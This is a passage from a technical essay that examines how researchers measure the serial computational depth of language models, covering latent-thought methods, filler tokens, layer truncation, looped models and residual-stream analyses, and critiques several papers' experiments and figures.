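|---|---|---|---|
| Dots or other fixed tokens | 72 | 12 layers | Nothing |
| Written words | 72 | 84 layers | One token per pass |
| Latent thoughts with feedback | 72 | 84 layers | One vector per pass |

Feeding a generated token back into the model lengthens the serial path as much as feeding back a vector, but the token carries less information. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each one can pass on at most 16 bits, whereas a vector in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers. A token also adds a serial step only if it depends on the earlier computation. If a model starts every answer with "Let's work through this", those words carry no information about the question and, like filler dots, add only room.

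Fixed tokens are therefore a useful control for latent thoughts with feedback, because they add the same number of positions and almost the same amount of computation without lengthening the serial path. Feedback also gives models with latent thoughts their high opaque serial depth.

### Dots that help without adding steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that room alone can greatly improve accuracy. A four-layer transformer was trained to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The items are strings of digits, added position by position, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. The network reached 100% accuracy when dots came before the answer, but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

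The dots let the network check many pairs at once. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs. One layer can add up a different pair at each dot, the next layer can look for a third item that completes the pair, and the one after that can collect the results at the answer position. More items require more dots but no more layers.

The network learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions whose steps could be computed in parallel, such as a list of all the pair sums. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with polynomially many dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰, so the conjectured limit on composing permutations of five objects still applies.

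### Coconut with and without feedback

Coconut and CODI both train a model to use latent thoughts with feedback. Coconut starts with written reasoning and replaces it with latent thoughts in stages. CODI trains a single model to answer both after written reasoning and after latent thoughts, and to have a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small with each method, using six latent thoughts. They also trained two controls. One went through the same stages as Coconut but used learned tokens without feedback, so its longest path was 12 layers instead of 84. The other kept the feedback but disrupted the stages by drawing examples from other stages with 30% probability.

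The two tasks were following links through a small graph described in sentences and solving arithmetic word problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, including after Aswal and colleagues removed the latent thoughts from the trained models.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
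| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| No-feedback control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Disturbed stages, with feedback | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph task, the extra path made little difference. Coconut scored 2.6 points higher than the no-feedback control, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The graphs are also shallow. Only 26 of the 500 questions had two or more candidate nodes five links from the start, and 12 layers are enough to follow five links even at two layers per link. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a network can use 84 layers.

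Arithmetic gives better evidence for feedback. Coconut scored 9.3 points higher than the control, although both had the same stages and number of extra positions. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the gap was 6.4 points (33.2% against 26.8%). The most direct explanation is that some problems benefit from a path longer than one pass. But the gap doesn't show how much longer, since a network using only one extra pass might have the same advantage.

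The training recipe can affect a model's score more than the longer path does. In the Llama experiment, the model with disturbed stages scored 51.7% on arithmetic, 18.5 points higher than ordinary Coconut, although both had the same feedback. CODI also beat Coconut on arithmetic in both experiments, but neither tested CODI without feedback, so we can't tell how much of its score depends on the longer path.

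Feedback may also be hard for a network to use. The last layer normally produces a vector suited to predicting the next word, while the first layer normally receives a vector that represents a word. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) argue in *Latent Thoughts Tuning* that this mismatch can make Coconut unstable, especially in larger models. On four sets of arithmetic problems, Coconut almost matched written reasoning in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (50.3% against 50.5% on average), but did much worse than written reasoning in a Llama model with 8 billion (41.5% against 61.7%).

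### Search patterns without a search

The Coconut paper had reported signs that the model's latent thoughts perform a breadth-first search, which explores several routes through the graph at once, extending each by one link per step. The evidence came from interrupting the model after each latent thought and measuring how likely it was to name each node. The probability was spread over several nodes at first, then concentrated on nodes that led to the target.

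Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the no-feedback control. Its latent thoughts all run at the same time, so the second cannot continue from the finished result of the first. The GPT-2 model with disturbed stages did have feedback, but it showed the reverse pattern, with probabilities that started high and fell at greater depths. Since the pattern can appear without feedback and be absent with it, it is not evidence that feedback carries out a search.

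The training stages are a more likely cause. Coconut and the no-feedback control were both trained to write the rest of a solution after latent thoughts had replaced its first steps. With more latent thoughts, they had to continue from a later step. A model trained this way would probably name nodes further along the route when interrupted later, even if its latent thoughts did not build on one another.

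Evidence from arithmetic had the same problem. Earlier researchers had read intermediate results out of CODI's latent thoughts with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an internal state, and took this as a sign that CODI uses its latent thoughts as a scratchpad. But the no-feedback control's latent thoughts matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did, even though the control solved far fewer problems.

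### Removing latent thoughts from a trained model

Coconut's accuracy on the graph task barely changed when its latent thoughts were removed, so it can answer these questions in one pass. But this doesn't prove that it didn't use the thoughts when it had them, because a network can have two ways of reaching an answer and fall back on one when it loses the other.

Aswal and colleagues therefore tested the thoughts while they were in place. They gave the model a different question, then restored internal states from the original question to see which ones brought back the original answer. On the graph task, restoring the latent thoughts had almost no effect, while restoring the states at the question's positions had a large effect. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent thoughts together worked best for Coconut and CODI. This suggests that the thoughts mattered for arithmetic but contributed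 little on the graph task.

But the thoughts could influence the answer even on the graph task. Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in each latent thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. In the Llama version of Coconut, making the thought five times as large along these directions changed half of the answers, while the same change along random directions changed none. The model doesn't normally produce vectors this large, so the test shows that the thoughts are connected to the answer but not that the model normally relies on them.

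A drop in accuracy when latent thoughts are removed does not by itself show that the model needed the longer path. Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7% without its thoughts, but removing them also takes away room and leaves the model with a format it may have had little practice with. In the Llama experiment, Coconut fell from 33.2% to 12.1%, and the no-feedback control fell slightly more, from 26.8% to 3.9%. The control's latent thoughts had never lengthened its path, so a shorter path cannot explain its drop.

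The GPT-2 model with disturbed stages even improved on arithmetic when its latent thoughts were removed, from 30.8% to 39.1%, which is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning. Its mixed training may have kept it in practice at writing out solutions. If it went back to writing them when the latent thoughts were missing, it would have replaced one long path with another. To rule this out, an experimenter has to limit what the model writes as well as remove the thoughts.

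### Chains in which the early steps stop mattering

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested CODI on a task with known intermediate results. The model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by m. This is

s(t) = s(t − 1) × x(t) + 1 (mod m).

With m = 50, a starting value of 7 and multipliers of 3 and 4, the state goes from 7 to 22 and then to 39, because 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which is 39 modulo 50. The network had three layers and six latent thoughts, so its longest path was 21 layers.

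On questions with two updates, the network computed and used the intermediate result. Liang and Pan showed this with activation patching, which replaces an internal state with the one from another input. The other input was a question with the same last multiplier but a different intermediate result. When they replaced the state just before the first latent thought, the model gave the other question's answer 90% of the time. The rate fell to 72% at the second latent thought and 0.5% at the fifth. Most of the path was therefore not needed to compute the intermediate result.

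For chains of four or more updates, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results from the latent thoughts. For chains of 31 updates, they varied the number of latent thoughts from 1 to 20, which lengthens the longest path from 6 layers to 63. The longer path did not reliably produce a longer series of intermediate results.

The network may not need the earlier results, because some updates merge states. When m = 50, multiplying by 10 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so 50 possible states become five. States 3, 8 and 13 all become 30, for example, so it no longer matters which of them came before. In general, a multiplier x merges states in groups of gcd(x, m), the largest number that divides both x and m.

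Merging also accumulates across updates. If the chain multiplies by 10 and later by 5, the original state has been multiplied by a multiple of 50, which leaves a remainder of zero, so nothing before the first of those updates can affect the answer. If m is prime, no multiplier from 1 to m − 1 merges any states, so every input still affects the answer.

We can calculate how many of the final multipliers are needed, on average, for their product to be a multiple of m, which makes all earlier inputs irrelevant. The table compares this number with the percentage accuracies that Liang and Pan report for chains of different lengths, up to 31 updates.

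| m | Final multipliers needed, on average | No extra tokens | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 45 | 8 | 39.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| 42 | 9 | 35.7 | 66.4 | 100.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| 44 | 15 | 18.4 | 34.2 | 97.3 |
| 49 | 16 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| 46 | 45 | 5.9 | 16.7 | 93.6 |
| 41, 43, 47 | Earlier inputs always matter | 2.1 to 5.4 | 8.3 to 8.7 | 28.7 to 100.0 |

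Accuracy falls for both CODI and the model without extra tokens as more of the chain affects the answer. Liang and Pan emphasize the difference between prime and composite values of m, but 46 is composite and almost as hard as a prime. Since 46 = 2 × 23, earlier inputs keep affecting the answer until the multiplier is exactly 23. With m = 48, a 31-step question usually depends on only the last few updates, so answering it correctly is not evidence of a 31-step chain.

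CODI did better than the model without extra tokens at every value of m, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path, because CODI also had six more positions and trained on written intermediate results. When Liang and Pan left out the written results and the related part of the training, they could no longer reliably read the late intermediate results from the latent thoughts.

CODI's failure at prime values doesn't show that it ran out of steps either. The task has a parallel shortcut, although Liang and Pan call it strictly sequential. Multiplying by 3 and adding 1, then multiplying by 4 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 12 and adding 5. Updates can therefore be combined in pairs, so 31 of them take five rounds. With m = 41, the model also did not reliably form the intermediate result on questions with only two updates, for which 21 layers should be plenty.

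Liang and Pan found similar behaviour in a task without arithmetic. It has 50 states and eight randomly generated functions, each of which gives a next state for every current state. Some functions are reversible, meaning that different states always lead to different next states, and others merge states. For chains of five functions:

- When every function merged states, all the intermediate results were readable in the latent thoughts.
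- With a mixture of functions, only the late ones were readable.
- When every function was reversible, the series of intermediate results broke down.

The extreme case is a function that maps every state to the same state, which erases the effect of every earlier step, like overwriting a memory cell. A test of serial depth should therefore use reversible functions, or at least count only the steps that can still affect the answer. Reversible functions can still allow parallel shortcuts, however, because they can be composed in pairs, like the shuffles of five cups.

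### Limits on written output

Researchers often measure what a model can do in one pass by telling it to answer directly and limiting its output. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) used limits of 32 tokens for grade-school word problems and multiple-choice questions, 64 for harder mathematics and 256 for programming. It compared the results with those from a chain-of-thought prompt and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

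A limit of 32 tokens still allows 32 forward passes. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, so its longest path under this limit is 896 layers. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, the 256-token limit for programming allows 16,384 layers in sequence. Kurtulush acknowledges that the short limits do not enforce a single pass, but argues that they leave no room for a written scratchpad.

A limit of 32 tokens is still enough for some short calculations. If a shop sells 40 pens in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, a model can find the total by writing "40/2=20, 40+20=60", which is well within the limit. A direct-answer prompt discourages this but doesn't prevent it, so researchers need to check what the model wrote.

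A token limit can also make a model look worse than it is. If the limit cuts a model off while it is writing out its reasoning, the model fails even on problems it could have solved in one pass. Kurtulush argues that the limit was high enough, because the models scored 68% to 95% on multiple-choice questions under the same 32-token limit. But a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so those scores don't show whether the models tried to write longer answers to the word problems.

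On the word problems, chain of thought raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 23.1% to 91.1% and Qwen-2.5-32B's from 39.9% to 93.8%. The added steps may not account for all of the gain, because written reasoning also provides more positions to compute in, and models have been trained on a great deal of it. A control with the same number of fixed tokens would help separate the effect of steps from that of room, though a model that has never learned to use such tokens might not benefit from them.

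A stricter test requires a single-token answer and stops generation after it. Later tokens in a longer answer come from later passes, so only the first reflects what the model can do in one pass. Text after the question, such as instructions or a second copy of the question, can still add room, so it should be the same for all models. The one-token limit must also cover any hidden reasoning. Kurtulush avoids this problem by testing only models without a hidden reasoning phase.

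### When a model fails after very few steps

Without written reasoning, a model may fail even on tasks that need little serial depth. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns each word a number from −99 to 99, then asked them to add up the values of some of the words. They report that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without chain of thought, whereas its reasoning version, R1, could carry out more than 100.

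Four steps don't exhaust the depth of a large language model, which can look up all four values at once and then add them in two rounds. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 12-layer network that added 32 three-digit numbers without generating intermediate steps. DeepSeek-V3's failure therefore suggests that it had not learned a reliable method for this task, rather than that it had too few layers.

Errors can also compound across steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 80% per step, it would get four steps right only 41% of the time, however many layers it had.

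In another experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell over successive turns even though no single pass had to do more. The model received one word per turn and wrote down the new total each time, so every turn required one lookup and one addition. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. Models also made more mistakes when the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier turns.

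A failure to multiply just two matrices would not reveal a depth limit, even though matrix multiplication looks like a stricter test than addition because the order of the matrices matters. Each entry in the product of two 2 × 2 matrices is the sum of two products, such as 3 × 5 + 2 × 4. A network can compute all four entries in parallel, with one round of multiplications and one of additions. A model that fails may be bad at arithmetic or lack the room to keep the entries apart.

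To look for a depth limit, we would first need a model that reliably multiplies two matrices. We could then test whether it fails as the number of matrices grows. The required depth would still grow slowly, because pairs of matrices can be multiplied in parallel.

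## What does removing layers or loops measure?

Another way to find out how much depth a trained network uses is to run it with some of its layers or loops left out, which is called truncation. The usual test is to cut the network to several depths, plot output quality against depth, and take the slope as the value of depth. This takes little compute because it needs no new training. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) varies the number of loops from one to four in some models and from one to eight in others. The paper treats this as isolating the loops' contribution, since the parameters stay the same.

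A truncated network can do badly for reasons unrelated to how many serial steps it has lost. For example, it may also have lost parameters, or the rest of the network may receive vectors unlike any it received in training.

### Removing layers from ordinary models

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed blocks of neighbouring layers from open language models. They chose the layers that least changed the direction of the vectors passing through them, then briefly trained the models to compensate for the removal. Llama-2-70B lost little accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, until nearly half of its layers were gone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the shallow layers store knowledge and the deeper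 layers matter more for reasoning.

The format of a test also affects how much damage it shows. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) took questions that a model could answer both in its own words and from a list of options. After parts of the model were removed, it often could not produce the answer but could still pick it from the list. On such questions, multiple-choice accuracy stays flat while accuracy on written answers falls. Format is not the whole explanation, however. When Gromov and colleagues had the truncated model write a chain of thought before each MMLU answer, its MMLU accuracy still held up much better than its accuracy on GSM8K.

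The mathematics results don't show that the truncated models ran out of steps either. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) tested models on problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B could greatly reduce its accuracy, but the remaining 31 layers are plenty for one addition and one subtraction. More likely, the missing layer held parameters that the model needs for arithmetic, or later layers could not work with the vectors they now received.

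Retraining a truncated model can restore some of its performance, but it changes what the test measures. Shrestha and colleagues retrained truncated models on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K's training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, and a Qwen model's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Even a full recovery would have shown only that a shallower network can learn the task, which would not establish that the original network had solved it in fewer steps. The partial recovery may mean that the task needs more depth, or only that a little training cannot replace the lost parameters.

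### Three changes at once

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) argues that removing loops from a looped model changes three things at once, even though the model keeps all its parameters and so seems better suited to this test. It reduces the number of block applications, or times the network runs a looped block. It reduces the distinct computation that these applications perform. It also changes the fit between the final state and the output step, which turns that state into probabilities for the next token. If a network always ran eight loops in training, its output step has only received states from the eighth loop.

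A poor fit can raise the loss even when the network ranks the possible tokens just as well. The output step gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing the ranking. Suppose a model always gives the top-ranked of two tokens a probability of 88%, but that token is correct only 60% of the time. The average loss is 0.92. Setting T = 1.45 lowers the top-ranked token's probability to 80% and the loss to 0.78, with the same token ranked first each time.

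The same problem arises when researchers add loops to a trained model. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, searched for the best layers to repeat in such models. They found that many loops improved text prediction only by making an overconfident model less confident, so they tuned the temperature separately for each candidate before comparing them.

### The Depth Control Protocol

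To separate the effects of truncation, Dau and colleagues propose the Depth Control Protocol, a set of alternative ways to run the same trained network. They apply it mainly to Sona, a looped model with 543 million parameters that they built. Sona has 16 ordinary layers followed by two looped blocks, which we can call A and B. A runs four times, then B runs four times, so the looped part of a normal run is A1 A2 A3 A4 B1 B2 B3 B4.

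The protocol compares four kinds of measurement:

- A prefix run is ordinary truncation. It keeps the first k applications, so k = 1 leaves only A1.
- A repeat run performs the first k applications, then repeats the last of them until the total reaches eight.
- A suffix run keeps the last k applications instead of the first k.
- The temperature control finds the best T for each depth and measures how much of the gap in loss remains.

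Dau and colleagues measured the loss on 200 mathematical texts that were not in Sona's training data. The table gives the loss in nats, the usual unit for a loss computed with natural logarithms.

| Run | Applications | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix, k = 1 | A1 | 2.643 |
| Repeat, k = 1 | A1 eight times | 1.960 |
| Repeat, k = 4 | A1 A2 A3, then A4 five times | 1.999 |
| Full run | A1 A2 A3 A4 B1 B2 B3 B4 | 1.217 |

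The usual test would compare only the first and last rows. They differ by 1.4251 nats, so the full run gives the correct token about four times as much probability on (geometric) average. The share of tokens Sona predicts correctly also rises from 59.6% to 71.5%.

The two repeat runs divide the gap into three parts. Writing L for the loss,

L(prefix 1) − L(full) = [L(prefix 1) − L(repeat 1)] + [L(repeat 1) − L(repeat 4)] + [L(repeat 4) − L(full)].

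Dau and colleagues attribute the first part, 0.683 nats or 47.9% of the gap, to the number of block applications. They attribute the second, −0.039 nats or −2.8%, to distinct iterations within a block. The third, 0.781 nats or 54.8%, comes from the composition of the two blocks, since only the full run uses block B.

In the temperature control, using the best temperature at each depth shrinks the gap by 25.6%, to 1.0599 nats, so poor calibration accounts for that share of the gap. This figure overlaps with the other three. It is a lower bound on the effect of a poor fit, because changing the temperature corrects only one kind of mismatch.

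Two other versions of Sona gave similar results. In one, from an earlier stage of development, distinct iterations contributed 0.5% of the gap. In the other, which had gone through reinforcement learning, they contributed −0.14%. Dau and colleagues conclude that this contribution is close to zero and that truncation overstates the value of depth in Sona by about a factor of two.

### A repeated block is also a chain of steps

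Each application in a looped model starts from the state that the previous one produced, so running A1 eight times is a chain of eight dependent applications, the same length as the chain in the full run. Going from the first row of the table to the second therefore adds seven serial steps without adding any parameters. Dau and colleagues write of the 47.9% share, "Nearly half of the apparent depth effect is not depth," but this does not follow if depth means serial depth.

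The "distinct iterations" comparison keeps the chain the same length. Both repeat runs apply block A eight times with the same parameters. By the paper's description, the iterations differ only in a learned vector that indicates which iteration the block is on. The −2.8% therefore measures what the network gains from changing this vector. It suggests that the vector is of little use, but doesn't measure whether more steps are useful. The third part also compares two chains of eight applications, so it measures the value of block B's parameters in their usual place, not the value of a longer chain.

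So Dau and colleagues exclude from depth the only part that could measure extra serial steps. Another looped model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and a single looped block, so every loop after the first is a repetition. Its loss falls by 1.84 nats between one loop and 32. Dau and colleagues count this as a substantial benefit of depth, although they count the same operation in Sona as something else.

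A network can also do real step-by-step work by repeating the same block. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to run small automata described in the prompt. The networks applied one two-layer block up to 32 times, and the block received no signal indicating which loop it was on. Loop k was the first at which the networks got the automaton's state after input k right.

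Zhou and colleagues then replaced one internal vector, at input 8 and loop 8, with the corresponding vector from a run on a different sequence. In all 237 pairs of sequences where this should have changed the later states, the network gave exactly the states and outputs that followed from the copied state, for all 24 remaining inputs. All ten networks they tested did this. The later steps therefore depended on the earlier result. But the Depth Control Protocol would find no contribution from distinct iterations in these networks, because repeating the first loop is the same as running them normally.

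Sona's 0.683-nat improvement from repetition need not come from a chain of reasoning. Repeating a block may simply push the state further in the same direction, or make it more like the states that the output step was trained to read. The published figures limit how much of the improvement a temperature change could explain. With the best temperature, a single application has a loss of 2.257, which is still 0.297 nats worse than eight repetitions without any correction. Correcting the repeated run as well could only widen this difference, so at least 43% of the improvement is not due to temperature.

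Comparing two truncated runs is also informative, because the output step is unprepared for both. With temperature corrected, going from A1 to A1 A2 A3 A4 lowers the loss by 0.403 nats. Both runs use only block A, and their best temperatures are almost the same (1.45 and 1.43). Dau and colleagues reject such comparisons because they change the number of applications and the number of distinct iterations together. However, if distinct iterations differ only in their label, and the label matters little, the comparison comes close to directly measuring the effect of three extra steps in series.

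In the suffix runs, keeping only B3 and B4 (two steps) gives a loss of 1.938, slightly better than eight repetitions of A1. Adding B1 and B2 in front of them (four steps) raises the loss to 2.358. The number of steps alone therefore does not explain Sona's loss, which also depends on which block runs and what state it receives.

Another control could test whether the repetitions in block A build on one another. An experimenter could calculate the change that A1 makes to the state once, then add that change eight times without running the block again. This would move the state further without a chain of dependent steps. If the loss fell as much as it does with real repetition, the gain would not depend on serial work. If it fell less, the later applications in real repetition would probably depend on the results of earlier ones, although the added changes might also have made the state too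 different from those the output step was trained on.

### The comparison with ordinary transformers

Dau and colleagues also applied the protocol to two ordinary 28-layer transformers, to check that it does not produce the same pattern in every network. Cutting Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to seven layers raised its loss from 0.90 to 10.69 nats. Filling the 21 missing places with copies of the seventh layer raised it further, to 14.20. The share for block applications was therefore −35.9%, and for Qwen3-1.7B it was −39.9%.

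These results show that extra applications don't automatically lower the loss, but they don't rule out a link between the gain in Sona and serial depth. Training prepares Sona's block to work on its own output, while the seventh layer of an ordinary transformer normally receives only the output of the sixth. We would therefore expect repetition to help in Sona and do harm in the ordinary transformer, whether or not Sona's repetitions carry out a useful chain of steps.

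The calibration problem did appear in ordinary transformers, accounting for 3.3% of the gap in Qwen2.5-Math and 14.5% in Qwen3 on mathematical text. On general text, with a deeper cut, it accounted for 16.5% in Qwen2.5-Math. Studies that remove layers and report the loss without adjusting the temperature therefore count some of this effect as part of the value of depth.

### Training at different depths

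The calibration problem depends on which depths a network was trained at. Sona always ran eight applications in training. Its best temperature was between 1.43 and 1.48 at one, two and four applications, then fell to 0.91 at eight. If the problem grew with the amount of missing computation, we would expect the temperature to change gradually.

Huginn, by contrast, was trained with a random number of loops, averaging 32. Its best temperature stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 from one loop to 32, and calibration explained essentially none of the gap (−0.6%). About 95% of the improvement in loss came within the first eight loops. Huginn also differs from Sona in size and training data, so this comparison alone cannot establish what caused the difference in results.

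Dau and colleagues therefore trained copies of one version of Sona for another 1,000 steps on the same data. Before this extra training, calibration accounted for 29.9% of the gap. The share was still 27.3% in a copy that continued to run all eight applications, but fell to 5.1% in a copy that ran a random number of applications from one to eight. Both copies received the same amount of training, so the schedule of depths must be responsible for most of this fall.

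The schedule also has to include the kinds of runs used in the test. In a first attempt, Dau and colleagues varied the number of iterations separately in each block, so every training run included both blocks. The tests with one, two and four applications used only block A, and the network still hadn't been trained with that block alone. The calibration share didn't fall in this copy, and was 34.0% after training.

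Training at varied depths also reduced the gap in loss between one application and all eight from 1.3955 to 0.1224 nats. Most of the reduction came from the loss with one application, which fell from about 2.84 to 1.70, while the loss with all eight rose from 1.44 to 1.58. After retraining, a single application came within 0.26 nats of the original network's loss with all eight. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the network had not been trained to stop early, not because it couldn't predict the text in fewer steps. This supports Dau and colleagues' view that loops bring little benefit in Sona. But retraining changes the parameters, so it does not show how many steps the original network used.

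They also tested the protocol on networks whose training schedules they controlled. During training, one copy always ran eight applications, another ran one to eight, and a third ran five to eight. They predicted in advance that calibration would account for more than 5% of the gap in the first and third, because the output steps of those two had never received states from the shorter runs. It accounted for about 23% and 12%, and almost none of the gap in the second. This is good evidence that the temperature control detects depths a network wasn't trained at. The experiment doesn't test whether the repeat runs can detect serial depth, because none of the three networks was known to use a chain of a particular length.

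Other looped models show why a model's quality at a depth it wasn't trained on can be misleading. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models predicted the words of a prompt after each loop. Ouro-1.4B, which was always trained with four loops, predicted 60.5% of tokens correctly at its best and 58.0% after two extra loops. Two versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning usually did best after one or two loops. Predicting the words of a problem is different from solving it, so these results don't establish that later loops harm the tuned models, as the usual reading of the slope would imply. The three models trained with random numbers of loops improved and then levelled off.

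A network can compute the correct answer and then lose it when run for more loops. The automaton networks that Zhou and colleagues trained to answer at loop 32 always gave the correct final state there, but their accuracy fell to 61% after one more loop and was 22% at loop 64. Zhou and colleagues also trained one set of networks to run exactly four loops more than the number of inputs, and another to run a random number from zero to eight more. Both sets ran the same number of extra loops on average, but on sequences of 32 inputs, accuracy at loop 64 was 30.0% for the networks trained with a fixed number of extra loops and 85.6% for those trained with a random number.

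### Likelihood and solved problems

All the results for Sona measure likelihood, the probability the network gives to the correct text. Dau and colleagues could not use task accuracy because Sona solved fewer than 10% of the target mathematics problems. Sona had completed 40,000 of the 110,000 steps planned for its main training, and they acknowledge that distinct iterations might become useful later. They used their own model because the protocol requires an exact record of the depths used in training, which developers seldom publish. The repeat runs have so far covered only one looped architecture, in versions that share the same early training.

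A small change in likelihood can accompany a large change in task accuracy. In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) turned a billion-parameter language model into a looped one and trained it with an average of four passes through the looped block. The model solved 40.9% of GSM8K problems with one pass per token and 56.2% with four. Yet its top-ranked token stayed the same across the four passes at 95.6% of positions. When the top-ranked token changed, the new one had almost always been among the top five after the first pass.

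These figures are compatible because a solution contains many tokens. If each token had an independent 4.4% chance of changing, about 99% of 100-token solutions would contain at least one change, and one wrong number can ruin a solution. The model always generated its most likely token, so changing the temperature could not have altered its answers. The calibration problem in Sona therefore cannot explain this gain.

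The difference between one pass and the full number of passes still overstates the benefit of looping. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen trained a second looped model with an average of eight passes, and an unlooped model on the same data. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

| Model | One pass | Usual number of passes | Loss from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped | 44.1 | – | – |
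| Looped, average of four | 40.9 | 56.2 | 15.3 |
| Looped, average of eight | 22.6 | 56.3 | 33.7 |

At their usual depths, the two looped models did equally well, both scoring about 12 points higher than the unlooped model. But truncation reduced one model's accuracy more than twice as much as the other's, so by the usual test its loops would appear more than twice as valuable. Truncation probably hurt the model that averaged eight loops more because it had been trained less on a single pass. The 12-point advantage is a better estimate of what looping added, though it still includes the effect of extra computation in training and at each token.

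Task accuracy also has confounders. Sukthanker and Cameron added a loop to a model with 0.8 billion parameters and gave an unlooped copy the same further training. The looped model scored 48% on mathematics problems and the copy 44%. But many of the copy's errors came from running out of tokens before it gave an answer. A rule that made it stop and answer in time raised its score to 54%, a larger gain than the loop's. When the rule was applied to both models and the copy could use as much computation as the looped model, the looped model scored 2.5 points higher. Loops added in the same way to models with 4 and 9 billion parameters brought no significant gain.

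Training a looped model to work in one pass can also recover some of the accuracy lost to truncation. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen had their four-pass model write solutions, then trained its looped block to produce the same solutions in one pass. One-pass accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.5%, so a single pass could do more than the first test had suggested. But four-pass accuracy also rose, from 56.2% to 62.7%, and the three extra passes still added 14.2 points.

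## What do measurements inside the network show?

Truncating a network changes the states that its remaining layers receive, which makes the results hard to interpret. Researchers can instead run the network at full depth and examine what each layer adds to the residual stream, or alter one internal state and trace the effects. These measurements can show where information moves and which layers have little effect, but they don't directly count the serial steps in a computation.

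### Short paths through deep networks

Much of this work goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Like transformers, these networks have a residual stream, so information can pass through each block of layers or go around it. A network with n blocks therefore has 2ⁿ paths, and most of them go through about half of the blocks. In one 110-layer network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths went through 19 to 35 blocks.

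Training improves a network by sending a correction signal, the gradient, backward from the output. Veit and colleagues found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on a path. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, although these made up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so the average path went through 11.5 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%.

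The gradient shows which paths contribute most to the training updates, but the trained network may depend on others. The paths are also not separate computations, because each block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything before it. Even a path of 17 blocks is a long serial computation if each block needs the previous block's result.

### The size and direction of an update

Csordás and colleagues measured how much each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B changes the residual stream, using ten random problems from GSM8K. For each layer, they divided the length of the vector it adds to the stream by the length of the vector it receives. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

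Part of the decline is expected, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. An update of length 5 is half as long as a stream of length 10, but only 5% as long as a stream of length 100.

They also compared the direction of each update with that of the stream, using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 0 suggests that the layer adds something new, a negative value that it erases something, and a positive value that it strengthens what is already there. Layers in much of the first half of the network tended to erase, while those in the second half tended to strengthen. Csordás and colleagues took this, together with the smaller updates, as a sign that the second half mainly refines a prediction. They caution that cosine similarity would not show a new feature that a layer writes while erasing another.

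A small update can also change the answer. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and the correct answer is 0.5 points behind a wrong one. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 that improves the correct answer's relative score by 1 point, the correct answer moves ahead, even though the update is only 1% of the stream's length. A much larger update might only lengthen the stream without changing the ranking of the answers. The size and direction of an update therefore don't show whether the answer depends on it or whether the layer needed earlier results to make it.

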